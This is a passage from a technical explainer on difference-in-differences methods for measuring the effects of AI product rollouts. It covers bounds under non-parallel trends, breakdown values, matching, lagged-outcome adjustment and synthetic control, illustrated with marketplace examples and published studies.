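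Their other application has a single start date but different amounts of exposure. They test whether the arrival of the potato, dated to 1700 everywhere, raised population more in countries with more suitable land. This resembles the worldwide release of a new AI model that matters more where there are more programmers. The estimated effect of suitable land on log population is 0.90 in Europe and 0.42 in Asia and Africa. The average of these two estimates, weighted by number of countries, is 0.55, but a regression on all 130 countries gives 0.81.

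The average of 0.55 holds each country's response fixed, whereas the regression estimate is closer to the effect of a small increase in suitable land, including any resulting increase in the response itself. With AI, a larger share of programmers might similarly make each programmer's use of a model more valuable, and the larger figure would then be the relevant one.

Chiu and colleagues re-analysed 49 political science studies from 2017 to 2023 that had used two-way fixed effects, and compared the original estimates with those from a prediction-based method like Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's. All 49 estimates kept their sign, and the median ratio of new to old estimates was 1.01. But individual ratios ranged from about a quarter to more than two, and in 18% of the studies the new estimate was less than 0.8 times the original.

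The new estimates were also less certain. The median standard error rose by 8%, and the number of statistically insignificant results increased from one to 12. Any change of method would probably have made some results insignificant, because nearly all the original results were significant, many of them only barely.

Only nine of the 49 studies had a single start date. In 27, the treatment could be switched off again, and the other 13 had staggered start dates without such reversals. Chiu and colleagues could compare a wider range of newer estimators for 11 of those 13. In eight of the 11, every estimator gave the same sign as the original estimate. In two more, the estimates with the opposite sign were tiny and statistically insignificant. In the last, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, with never-treated units as the comparison group, gave a large, significant effect in the opposite direction.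 In five of the 11 studies, at least four of the newer estimates were insignificant.

Differing trends were a bigger threat than the choice of estimator. Chiu and colleagues examined this in the 42 studies with enough pre-treatment data. They first subtracted the bias estimated for the last period before treatment, assuming that it stayed constant afterwards. Half the studies then had no significant effect. When they also let the bias change in each later period by up to half its largest pre-treatment change, only eight of the 42 still had a significant effect.

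## Bounding the effect when trends differ

Researchers who can't justify assuming δ = 0 can often still justify a limit on its size. In the marketplace example, the DiD estimate is 5 listings. If δ lies between −3 and 3, the tool's effect lies between 2 and 8. Economists call this partial identification, because the assumptions narrow the effect to a range instead of a single number. A larger sample makes the estimated ends of the range more precise but doesn't narrow the range itself.

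Manski and Pepper (2018) applied this approach to US gun laws in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, after dozens of studies had disagreed about whether letting people carry guns affects crime. They studied Virginia, Maryland and Illinois, and replaced exact assumptions with limits on how much a state's crime rate would change over time without the law, how much two states' rates would differ in the same year, and how much the gap between states would change. The last of these is a limit on δ, and they set its size by looking at how far the gap had moved before the law.

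The crime study had figures for whole states, so it could treat the earlier movements as known. A study that uses a sample of users or conversations also has to allow for error in the measured pre-trend.

### Two ways to limit δ

Rambachan and Roth's *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2022) revises their 2019 paper, adding confidence intervals and a wider choice of limits. The symbol δₜ denotes how much the gap in period t would differ from the gap in the reference period, period 0, if there were no rollout. Before the rollout, and without anticipation, δₜ is the lead for that period, so researchers can estimate it.

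The relative-magnitudes restriction limits each later change in the gap to a multiple, M̄, of the largest change between neighbouring periods before the rollout:

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × largest earlier change, for t ≥ 0

Setting M̄ = 0 assumes parallel trends. With M̄ = 1, each change after the rollout can be as large as the largest one before it. This restriction suits gaps driven by irregular shocks, if later shocks are likely to be about as large as earlier ones.

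The smoothness restriction suits gaps that drift. It limits how much the slope of δ can change from one period to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M, for every t

With M = 0, the drift is a straight line, and the researcher subtracts the extrapolated pre-trend. M is in the units of the outcome, while M̄ is a ratio. Both restrictions compare movements before and after the rollout, so the leads and lags must share a baseline.

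In the marketplace, the gap widened by 3 listings before the launch. Setting M̄ = 1 therefore bounds the effect between 2 and 8 listings. Under the smoothness restriction, extending the earlier trend in a straight line gives δ = 3, so the effect is 2 plus or minus M.

The breakdown value is the smallest M̄ or M at which a finding no longer holds. Ignoring sampling noise, the finding that the tool increased listings breaks down at M̄ = 5/3 (about 1.67) and at M = 2. A stronger finding has a lower breakdown value. For example, the claim that the tool added more than 1 listing fails at M̄ = 1.33.

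### Bounds for two converging states

In the earlier example of two converging states, a useless tool appears to raise AI use by 0.409 in logs after four quarters. The gap closed by 0.193 in the first of the four quarters before the launch and by 0.136 in the last. After *h* quarters with the tool, the ranges are:

relative magnitudes: DiD ± h × M̄ × 0.193

smoothness: DiD − h × 0.136 ± M × h(h + 1)/2

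The factor h(h + 1)/2 appears because the slope can be off by M in the first quarter, 2M in the second, and so on, and these errors add up.

| Quarters with the tool | DiD | Range with M̄ = 1 | Range with M = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.31 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.23 | −0.16 to 0.61 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.25 to 0.90 | −0.23 to 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.36 to 1.18 | −0.38 to 0.12 |

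All the ranges include the true effect of zero, but they are wide. After four quarters, the range under M̄ = 1 runs from a 30% fall in use to more than a tripling. The smoothness range runs from a 32% fall to a 12% rise. It is about a third as wide but grows faster, and it would be the wider range from the 15th quarter onwards.

The limits also have to be large enough to allow for the actual difference in trends. The finding that the tool raised use has a breakdown value of M̄ = 0.53, so a researcher who chose M̄ = 0.5 would conclude that the tool increased use by at least 2%, even though it had no effect. M̄ = 0.5 is too small because the gap closes by 0.121 in the first quarter after launch, which is 0.63 times the largest earlier change.

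Under the smoothness restriction, any M below 0.013 would give bounds that exclude zero and imply that the tool reduced use. The slope had already changed by as much as 0.021 between quarters before the launch, which rules out such a small M. A study with only one quarter-to-quarter change before the launch can't make this check, because it takes two changes to see whether the slope is constant.

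### Limits that reflect the cause of the gap

The relative-magnitudes range is so wide partly because it allows the two states to start moving apart again, which is unlikely if the gap comes from convergence. Rambachan and Roth's method accepts any limits that a researcher can write as linear inequalities, so it can include limits based on convergence.

Suppose a researcher is confident that the low-use state would have kept catching up, but no faster than in the last quarter before the launch. The gap would then close by 0 to 0.136 each quarter. After four quarters, δ would be between 0 and 0.543, and the effect between −0.13 and 0.41. This range is about a third as wide as the one with M̄ = 1, and the researcher doesn't need to know β to calculate it.

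A similar restriction works for a region that adopts after an unusually bad year. In the tax-office example, the shortfall was 8 returns per clerk, so M̄ = 1 allows δ to be anywhere from −8 to 8. If, without AI, the office would at worst have stayed where it was and at best have recovered fully, δ lies between 0 and 8, which halves the range.

Researchers who expect a smooth drift but have no basis for choosing M can also use the data to set the limit, by capping later changes in slope at a multiple of the largest earlier change. With a multiple of 1, the range in the convergence example is −0.35 to 0.08.

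### A low breakdown value in practice

Sampling noise widens these ranges. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for error in the leads as well as in the estimated effect, and their software, HonestDiD, calculates them for both restrictions. Researchers who use it usually report the breakdown value for statistical significance, which is the M̄ at which the confidence interval first includes zero. In the small marketplace study, the ordinary confidence interval already runs from 0 to 10, so this breakdown value is about 0, even though without sampling noise the range would exclude zero until M̄ reached 1.67.

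*High-Volume, Low-Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (Anteneh, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a very low value. Between April 2020 and March 2024, 40 English hospitals opened surgical hubs, which keep planned operations apart from emergency care. Compared with 61 hospitals that never opened one, hubs raised senior doctors' productivity by an estimated 14.5%. None of the monthly coefficients before opening is individually significant. A joint test of the last 12 months before opening doesn't reject parallel trends (p = 0.446), but a joint test of all the available months does, at the 1% level.

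Anteneh and colleagues suspect that the longer test rejects too easily and picks up disruption from the pandemic, but they accept that these arguments aren't conclusive. They therefore calculated a breakdown value for the average effect over the opening month and the following 12 months. The effect is still significant at M̄ = 0.060 but not at 0.065. This means the result loses significance if the gap can change each month by only about 6% of its largest change before opening.

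Part of the reason is noise. The estimate for these 13 months is £0.35 of extra output per £1 of senior doctors' time, with a standard error of £0.14. The ordinary confidence interval therefore starts at about £0.07, and a small violation of parallel trends is enough to bring the lower end to zero. The method of Callaway and Sant'Anna gives almost the same estimate with a standard error of £0.22, so its result isn't significant even at M̄ = 0.

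The length of the window matters too, because the permitted changes add up. For an average over *h* periods, the range extends in each direction by

M̄ × (h + 1)/2 × largest earlier change

With 13 months, the multiplier is 7, so M̄ = 0.06 allows an average error of about 0.4 times the largest monthly change. The same M̄ would allow much less error in a study with two periods. Anteneh and colleagues chose the 13-month window partly for this reason. They don't claim that their headline estimate, which covers up to four years, is more robust.

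Low breakdown values may be common. When Chiu and colleagues applied a similar limit, with M̄ set to 0.5, only eight of the 42 studies they examined still had a significant effect.

### A shock that arrives with the launch

Limits based on the pre-trend assume that the gap's past changes indicate how far it can move. This assumption can fail, as in the earlier example where a new model comes out in launch week and raises average pay by 0.2 percentage points more in the treated state. If the gap had never moved before, its largest earlier change is zero, and so is M̄ times that change. The range is then a single wrong number, however large M̄ is.

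A smoothness limit can cover such a shock if M is at least 0.2, but there is no reason in the leads to choose an M that large. A sign restriction is more useful if the researcher knows the direction of the shock but not its size. Here δ can't be negative, so the DiD estimate is an upper limit on the product's effect.

Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, proposes a different yardstick, which uses the comparison region's behaviour after the launch. Consider two versions of the marketplace, both with parallel pre-trends and a DiD estimate of 5:

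| Change in listings | North before | South before | North after | South after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South continues as before | +3 | +3 | +8 | +3 |
| South suddenly falls | +3 | +3 | +3 | −2 |

Researchers can forecast North's gain without the tool from South's change over the same period or from North's own past trend. If South continues as before, both methods forecast a gain of 3 listings. If South suddenly falls, the forecasts disagree. Perhaps the whole market had a bad quarter and the tool protected North's sellers from it, or perhaps only South had a bad quarter and the tool did nothing.

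Rambachan and Roth's relative-magnitudes limit gives exactly 5 in both versions. Leavitt calls the difference between forecasts discordance, and uses the largest one as the limit:

|δ| ≤ M × largest difference between South's change after the launch and any earlier change in either region

With M = 1, the range is still the single value 5 if South continues as before, but it becomes 0 to 10 if South falls. The width shows how much the answer depends on parallel trends. A wider range doesn't make parallel trends less plausible, because if every region had the same bad quarter, parallel trends would hold and the range would still widen.

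Like Koumou and Tsyawo's test, Leavitt's limit can't detect a shock that affects only North, because it doesn't use North's change after the launch. If demand there rose by 5 listings per seller just as a tool with no effect launched, the range would still be exactly 5.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Limits based on past gaps also don't explain why trends differ, and a study with a single period before the launch can't use them. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, start from the characteristic that a study failed to measure. They prove that the resulting error is a product of four factors:

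error = alignment × trend × selection × scale

Selection measures how differently the characteristic is distributed in the treated and comparison regions. Trend measures how well the characteristic predicts how the outcome would have changed without treatment. Alignment measures whether the characteristic affects selection and trends in matching ways. Trend and alignment can't exceed 1, but selection can be much larger. Researchers can estimate scale from their data.

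Their example compares teenage employment in 584 counties in US states that raised the minimum wage in 2007 with employment in 1,377 counties where the federal minimum still applied. The simple estimate is a fall of 2.77%. Adjusting for measured characteristics such as population, education and poverty changes it to 3.66%. The 0.89-point difference breaks down as

0.0089 = 0.194 × 0.117 × 2.548 × 0.154

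The two groups of counties differ a great deal (the selection factor is 2.548). But the measured characteristics explain only 1.4% (0.117²) of the variation in employment trends among the comparison counties, so adjusting for them changes little.

The same formula gives the share of the variation in trends that a hidden characteristic would need to explain to account for the whole 2.77% fall. Suppose the characteristic differs between the groups as much as all the measured ones together. It would need to explain only 0.5% of the variation if its alignment is perfect, but about 13% if its alignment is 0.194, like that of the measured characteristics. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a correlation that nobody can measure, although researchers can argue about specific candidates for the hidden characteristic. In an AI study, an obvious candidate is the share of programmers in each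 region.

The minimum-wage result looks less robust when compared with the pre-trend. In 2006, before the increases, teenage employment in the treated counties fell by 3.9% relative to the other counties, or 3.8% after the adjustment. The adjusted estimate of 3.66% therefore has a breakdown value of about 0.96, even without allowing for sampling noise. Wang and colleagues suggest using both approaches when the data allow it.

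### Anticipation and drift in the same pre-trend

The limits so far assume that the whole pre-trend comes from drift. Fenaroli proves that the data can't separate drift from anticipation, because a pre-trend is the sum of the two:

pre-trend = drift + change in anticipation

Any amount of anticipation fits the data if the drift is correspondingly larger or smaller. Without a limit on either, the effect could have any value.

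With limits on both, the pre-trend becomes useful again. Suppose nobody in the marketplace anticipated the tool in winter, and M̄ = 1. Different amounts of anticipation in spring then imply different ranges:

| Effect of anticipation on North's spring listings | Drift before launch | Range for the tool's effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (some sellers get early access by VPN) | 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
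| −2 (sellers hold back listings) | 5 | −2 to 8 |

If early users add 1 listing per seller before the launch, only 2 of the 3 listings in the pre-trend are drift. The permitted violation after the launch shrinks, so allowing for this anticipation narrows the range. If sellers instead hold back listings before the launch, the true drift is larger than the pre-trend, and the finding that the tool increased listings no longer holds. A researcher who doesn't know which happened has to report the whole range from −2 to 8.

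Fenaroli therefore replaces the single breakdown value with a frontier, a line separating the combinations of anticipation and drift for which a finding holds from those for which it fails. When a policy has a clear announcement date, changes between the announcement and the start help show how much anticipation is realistic. One of Fenaroli's applications is Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans prescription drug insurance two years after it was announced. People seem to have postponed purchases before it began. Allowing for this lowers the breakdown value, but the finding that the policy increased drug spending still holds at M̄ = 1.

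A supplier's waitlist could provide similar evidence for an AI tool. The sign-up dates would show when sellers first knew about the tool, and the listings of those who signed up would show whether they held back.

### Choosing M̄

Rambachan and Roth leave the choice of M̄ to the researcher. They suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when a study has similar numbers of periods before and after treatment, and recommend reporting results for a range of values.

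The M̄ = 1 benchmark is safer when there are more earlier periods. Suppose each quarter's change in the gap is equally likely to be the largest. With four changes before the launch and one after, there is a one in five chance that the later change is the largest, which would make M̄ = 1 false. With four changes before the launch and four after, the chance that M̄ = 1 is false rises to one in two. Even then, the range will often include the true effect, because it allows all four later changes to go in the same direction.

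*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test that needs no M̄. The researcher subtracts a proposed effect from the change in the gap after the launch, then ranks the remainder by size among the changes before the launch. If the remainder is among the largest 5%, the researcher rejects the proposed effect. The confidence interval contains all the effects that the test does not reject.

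The test doesn't require parallel trends. The regions can drift apart steadily, as long as the size of the changes has the same distribution over time. That condition fails when regions converge, because the changes shrink and the test becomes too likely to miss real effects. It also fails early on an S-curve, where the changes grow and the test would detect effects that don't exist.

The test also needs many earlier periods. In the convergence example, which has only four, the range for the first quarter after launch is −0.07 to 0.31, the same as with M̄ = 1. Even if a change of any given size were equally likely in every quarter, this would be an 80% interval, not a 95% one. A supplier with two years of weekly data would have about 100 earlier changes to use, provided the weekly figures don't follow a changing seasonal pattern.

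The breakdown value depends on the data frequency and on which pre-launch periods are used. With annual instead of quarterly data, the largest earlier change in the convergence example is 0.652, and the bounds at M̄ = 1 are −0.24 to 1.06 instead of −0.36 to 1.18. The breakdown value rises from 0.53 to 0.63, although the states and the tool are the same. Using only the last two quarters before the launch raises it to 0.67. A researcher who tries several versions could therefore make a result look more robust than it is.

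It is best to fix the type of restriction, the length of the window, the scale and a main value of M̄ before post-launch outcomes are available. The researcher can make these choices then because the pre-launch data already show how far the gap has moved. Publishing results for other values of M̄ lets readers who disagree with the main value apply their own.

The supplier usually knows the most about why some regions got the product first, but it also has the most to gain from a small limit M̄. It makes more sense for the supplier to publish its reasons for the launch order and for researchers without a stake in the product to choose M̄.

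## Trend controls, matching and synthetic regions

Bounds are often too wide to guide a decision, so many researchers try to remove the differential trend and report a single estimate instead. Every method of removing it replaces parallel trends with another assumption, which can also be false.

### A separate trend for each region

The simplest correction adds a linear time trend for each region to the two-way fixed-effects regression. This assumes that without the rollout, each region would have stayed on its own trend line, apart from changes all regions share. Convergence breaks this assumption, which is why the correction earlier turned a false gain into a false loss.

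The correction can fail even when there is no drift at all. The regression fits each line to every quarter, including those after the launch, so part of an effect that builds up or fades goes into the line. Suppose the gap between two regions would have stayed constant, and a tool adds an average of 2.5 listings over its first four quarters:

| Effect in each quarter | Estimate with 2 earlier quarters | Estimate with 8 earlier quarters |
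|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

In the middle row, with two quarters of data before the launch, the fitted line rises by 0.9 listings a quarter, although listings were not rising before the launch. The regression treats the tool's growing benefit as a trend that was already there, so the tool appears slightly harmful. The fitted line is flatter when there are more quarters before the launch.

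This problem affected a well-known study of the US divorce reforms, *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?* (Friedberg, 1998), which used data for 1968 to 1988. In a model with only state and year effects, the estimated effect of the reforms was almost zero. When Friedberg added state trends, the estimate rose to 0.447 divorces per 1,000 people a year, almost 10% of the average rate of 4.6.

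In *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, Wolfers (2005) reproduced these figures and noticed that the estimate had moved in the wrong direction. Divorce rates in reforming states were, if anything, rising slightly relative to other states before the reforms, so removing that trend should have made the estimate smaller.

In California, for example, the divorce rate, adjusted for state and year effects, jumped after the 1970 reform, returned to its old level by about 1980 and then fell below it. Friedberg's data included only two years before the reform, so the fitted trend line for California slopes steeply downwards. Measured against that line, a temporary jump looks like a large and lasting increase, as in the bottom row of the table.

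Wolfers extended the data back to 1956 and estimated a separate effect for each two-year period since reform, so that the state trends captured only the drift. In these estimates, the divorce rate was 0.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 higher for about a decade after reform, with or without state trends. The long-run estimates still depended on whether the regression included them.

Even the short-run increase may not be real. Lee and Solon (2011), in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, started from Wolfers's estimate with state trends, a rise of 0.342 in the first two years. The estimate fell to 0.104 when they left out California and to 0.141 when they weighted all states equally. When they used the logarithm of the divorce rate, they found no sign of an increase. They argue that a jump at the reform date is fairly easy to detect, but that separating an effect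 that changes over time from a different trend in every state is much harder with the same data.

A study that adds regional trends to a single before-and-after effect will therefore tend to understate an AI tool whose effect grows over time.

### Matching and regression to the mean

Researchers can instead compare treated units with untreated ones that had similar outcomes before the rollout. This assumes that units with similar past outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the rollout.

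Suppose North's sellers average 50 listings in spring and South's average 40, and no seller's underlying activity changes by summer. The tool has no effect, so ordinary DiD correctly gives zero. To remove the gap of 10, a researcher matches each North seller with a South seller who posted the same number of listings in spring.

Some of those South sellers are usually that active, but others happened to have a good quarter. If 80% of the variation among South's sellers is lasting and 20% is luck, the matched sellers' usual average is 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48. In summer they fall back from 50 to 48. North's sellers stay at 50, because the researcher used all of them and their luck averages out. Matched DiD therefore estimates an effect of 2, though the tool's true effect is zero.

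Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, credit Daw and Hatfield with showing that matching can bias a sound comparison in this way. They derive the error for cases where parallel trends fails too. Without other measured characteristics, it is

error after matching = (1 − r) × gap there would have been after the launch without the tool

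Here r is the reliability of past outcomes, the lasting share of their variation. Ordinary DiD's error is the change in the gap, so matching is better if trends differ a lot and past outcomes are reliable:

| Gap without the tool, spring to summer | Error of DiD | Error after matching on one quarter | Error after matching on four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 13 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
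| 10 to 18 | 8 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Matching on four quarters raises the reliability from 0.80 to 0.94, provided that luck in one quarter is unrelated to luck in the next.

Ham and Miratrix apply their results to a study of Missouri schools that lost their head teacher. Test scores in those schools were already declining, so the original researchers matched them with schools that had similar past scores and pupils. Ham and Miratrix conclude that the matching probably reduced the error.

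Their formula assumes that lasting characteristics determine who gets treated. If the marketplace had given the tool to sellers because they posted many listings in spring, the treated sellers would have been lucky too. Both groups would then fall back in summer, and matching would remove the bias. Whether to match therefore depends on whether the supplier chose who got the tool based on recent results or on something more permanent, such as language.

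### Adjusting for the starting gap

Lagged-outcome adjustment is the regression version of matching on the past. In its simplest form,

estimate = gap after the launch − β × gap before the launch

where β is the share of a starting difference that usually remains, estimated from the waiting regions. DiD is the same formula with β fixed at 1, so it assumes that the whole gap would have remained.

This makes the adjustment well suited to proportional convergence. In the earlier example of two converging states, DiD estimates an effect of 0.409 for a tool that has no effect. Because 62.7% of the log gap remains after a year, the adjusted estimate is −0.689 − 0.627 × (−1.099) = 0.

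The result depends on estimating β correctly, and noise in past outcomes pulls the estimate of β towards zero. If 13% of the variation in the starting index is noise, as the Claude data suggest, ordinary regression gives a β of about 0.55. The adjusted estimate is then −0.09, a false loss of 9%.

The adjustment also fails if the two states are not converging to the same level. If a low-use state would have stayed equally far behind indefinitely, DiD is correct, but the adjustment assumes the state would have been catching up and so produces an estimated loss of about 34%.

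A researcher who can't choose between the two assumptions may still be able to use both estimates as limits. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, prove that DiD gives the higher estimate when two conditions hold:

- Among comparison units, starting one unit higher predicts ending less than one unit higher, whatever the starting point.
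- The treated group starts lower across the whole distribution of outcomes. If it starts higher, DiD gives the lower estimate.

Researchers can check both conditions in the data. If they hold, and either parallel trends or the equal-past assumption is also true, the effect lies between the two estimates. The data cannot show whether either assumption is true. Suppose the tool has no effect and the low-use state falls further behind anyway, from −1.099 to −1.3. DiD then gives −0.20 and the adjustment gives −0.61, so the true effect of zero lies outside the range.

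Ding and Li re-analyse a classic study of fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. New Jersey restaurants started with about three fewer full-time-equivalent employees than those in Pennsylvania. DiD gives a gain of 2.4 employees per restaurant, but lagged-outcome adjustment gives 0.3. In their example on flood relief and German elections, β, the coefficient on the lagged outcome, is almost exactly 1, and both methods estimate an effect of about 7.1 percentage points.

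### Building a synthetic region

Synthetic control is for cases where no single waiting region resembles the treated one but a mixture might. It chooses a weight w for each waiting region to minimise

sum over earlier periods of (treated region's outcome − weighted average of waiting regions)²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect is the treated region's outcome after the launch minus the same weighted average.

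In the marketplace, suppose East and West are waiting for the tool as well as South:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 44 | 50 | 62 | |
| South | 37 | 40 | 47 | 0.5 |
| East | 51 | 60 | 73 | 0.5 |
| West | 30 | 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Synthetic North | 44 | 50 | 60 | |

Synthetic North matches North exactly before the launch and reaches 60 in summer, so the estimated effect is 2 listings. DiD against the plain average of the three regions gives 4.7.

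The method assumes that a mixture of regions that reproduces the treated region's past would also have reproduced its future without the rollout. Two earlier quarters are very weak support for this, because a mixture of three regions can fit two numbers exactly by chance. The mixture may then include regions that happened to have a good winter, and these fall back as the matched sellers did. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, cite an upper limit on the bias that shrinks with more earlier periods but grows with more comparison regions, which provide more ways to fit noise.

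A long history doesn't help if the treated region is an extreme case. The District of Columbia had the highest Claude use per person in the August 2025 data, and no weighted average of the states can reach it, so researchers would have no synthetic match if a supplier launched there first. *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) allows negative weights and a constant gap between the treated region and its synthetic version. Both make a fit easier, but negative weights extrapolate beyond the range of data from the waiting regions.

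### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Difference In Differences*, combine the two methods. Their estimator has three steps:

1. Choose region weights that make the waiting regions' past parallel to the treated regions' past. A constant gap is allowed, and a penalty on large weights spreads them over more regions.
2. Choose weights for the earlier periods, so that in the waiting regions the weighted average of those periods differs from the later average by the same amount everywhere.
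3. Run DiD with both sets of weights.

The result is

estimate = treated regions' change − weighted average of waiting regions' changes

where each change runs from the weighted earlier average to the later one. Parallel trends now has to hold only for the weighted comparison. It still fails if something unrelated to the product hits the treated region at launch.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues test the estimator on California's cigarette tax increase, using 19 years of earlier data and 38 other states. The estimates are in packs per person per year:

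| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| DiD | −27.3 | 17.7 |
| Synthetic control | −19.6 | 9.9 |
| Synthetic DiD | −15.6 | 8.4 |
| Synthetic control allowing a constant gap | −11.1 | 9.5 |

Before the tax, smoking in California clearly did not move in parallel with the average of the other states, so the DiD estimate is the least credible. But nobody knows the true effect, and the other three estimates differ by almost a factor of two.

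Simulations have a known answer. In a 2020 draft, Arkhangelsky and colleagues modelled wages in 50 US states, added a treatment with no effect, and chose the treated states in a way that resembled real minimum-wage laws. The table gives the typical error in standard deviations:

| Simulated wages | DiD | Synthetic control | Synthetic DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| Only constant gaps and shared changes | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
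| No constant gaps or shared changes | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

Synthetic DiD performs best in the full model and close to best in the others. The methods differ more in country data, which matters for studies comparing AI rollouts across countries. When Arkhangelsky and colleagues simulated GDP in 111 countries and assigned treatment based on democracy, the average error was 0.187 for DiD, 0.017 for synthetic control and almost zero for synthetic DiD.

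The simulations favour synthetic methods in one respect, because temporary shocks never influence which places get treated. They therefore provide little evidence about how these methods perform when a region buys an AI system after a bad year. *Triply Robust Panel Estimators* (2025) tests newer estimators on similar simulated wages and GDP, so its comparisons have the same limitation.

For products that launch in waves, Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences Estimation*, provide software that handles staggered dates.

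### Common shocks with unequal exposure

Those simulations use a factor model, which also explains when a synthetic region should work:

outcome without the tool = region's level + shared change + exposure × common shock + noise

Without the product term, this is the model in which parallel trends holds. With it, and with a single common shock,

δ = difference in exposure × change in the common shock

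In the earlier example of an AI model that raises programmers' pay, exposure is programmers' share of all wages, which is 6% in the treated state and 2% in the comparison state. If we average the comparison state equally with another state at 10%, the combined exposure is also 6%, so average pay in the combination would rise as much as in the treated state.

The weights for a synthetic region are usually chosen to fit past outcomes, which reflect exposure only if the shock has already varied. If no earlier AI model affected programmers' pay, the state with a 2% share of programmers could fit the treated state's past perfectly and still be a bad comparison. Also matching on the share of programmers partly fixes this, if that share is the right measure of exposure.

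Some estimators calculate the exposures and shocks directly from untreated data, which also requires a long history. *Impact of Tobacco Advertising Restrictions in Switzerland* (2026) uses one of these, a factor model, alongside staggered DiD to study billboard bans. As a check, it re-estimates the effects with the bans dated five, six or seven years early, when the effect should be zero. Most of these estimates were small. But the earlier dates left less data for the factor model, and its estimates for the years before the false dates fluctuated, a sign that it no longer fitted well.

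### A variable that shares the confounder

Sometimes researchers know what is causing the drift but can measure it only roughly. In *Confounds and Pre-trend Testing*, Sun and Shapiro explain a method for such cases that Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro published in 2019. It needs a second variable that responds to the same hidden cause but not to the treatment. Researchers use the pre-trends in the two variables to work out how to convert movements in one into movements in the other.

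Suppose North's sellers are taking up rival chatbots faster than South's, which would raise their listings even without the marketplace's tool. The second variable could be the number of people in each region who use chatbots for cooking or health questions. That number should follow the general spread of AI, and there is no obvious reason a listing tool would change it.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
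|---|---|---|
| Widening of the gap in listings | 3 | 5 |
| Widening of the gap in chatbot use, in points | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Before the launch, each point of chatbot use is associated with 3/0.6 = 5 listings. The spread of chatbots therefore explains 5 × 0.4 = 2 of the 5 later listings, and the tool's effect is 3. The equivalent regression uses the date of the coming rollout as an instrument for chatbot use.

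Adding chatbot use as a control variable removes only part of the drift from the estimate. Chatbot use is a noisy measure of the hidden cause, so an ordinary regression gives it too small a coefficient. In a similar example from Sun and Shapiro, labour demand affects teenage employment around minimum-wage increases, but researchers can observe it only through a rough proxy such as employment among prime-age adults.

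The method fails if something else caused the pre-trend. If sellers had held back listings in winter because they were waiting for the tool, the conversion rate of 5 would be wrong. The estimate also becomes very unstable when the second variable barely moves before the launch. If the gap in chatbot use had widened by 0.2 points instead of 0.6, the same calculation would give an effect of −1.

### When the methods disagree

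Disagreement between two methods may only reflect how they are built. Lagged-outcome adjustment always differs from DiD by (1 − β) times the starting gap. In the minimum-wage example, this is 0.712 × 3.01 = 2.14 employees, which accounts for the entire difference between the two estimates, 2.4 and 0.3. The size of the difference shows that the choice of assumption matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which assumption is true.

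Agreement between matching and synthetic control estimates can be uninformative. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* studied hospital payments and found that matching raised one estimated difference in mortality from 0.39 to 0.86, close to the synthetic control estimate. Both methods selected hospitals on the same past outcomes and characteristics, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

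A more useful check is to hold back the last periods before the launch and test how well each method predicts them. In the example of the two converging states, if we pretend that the launch came a year early, DiD gives a false effect of 0.652 and lagged-outcome adjustment gives zero. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) ran this check on share returns, holding back the 30 days before the event. Synthetic control came closest to the correct answer of zero, and it also gave the smallest estimate of the effect after the event.

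How well each method fits the data before the event can also show why estimates differ. *A Game of Throngs* (2026) applied four methods to a single municipality, Bakio, to study how tourism changed its economy. Where two-way fixed effects gave a substantially different estimate from the main synthetic method, it had also failed to reproduce Bakio's path before 2017, which is a good reason to discount that estimate. But neither comparing methods nor checking their earlier fit can detect a shock that coincides with an AI launch.

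*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) proposes a doubly robust estimator, which needs only one of the two methods' assumptions to hold. Researchers therefore don't have to choose between the methods, but the estimator doesn't help when both assumptions are false.

Quispe and Grijalba give a striking example of disagreement in an AI study. They compared activity on the software platform GitHub in 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch with 27 where it wasn't, using 11 earlier quarters. The estimated effects per 100,000 people were:

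| Outcome | Baseline average | DiD | Synthetic control | Synthetic DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 741.5 | 899 | 595 | 646 |
| Projects | 1,097.8 | 1,657 | 465 | 205 |
| Developer accounts | 527.4 | 579 | 14 | 52 |

All three DiD estimates are statistically significant, but the only significant synthetic estimate is the synthetic DiD estimate for uploads. DiD implies that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developer accounts, while synthetic DiD gives an increase of about 10% that could be due to chance.

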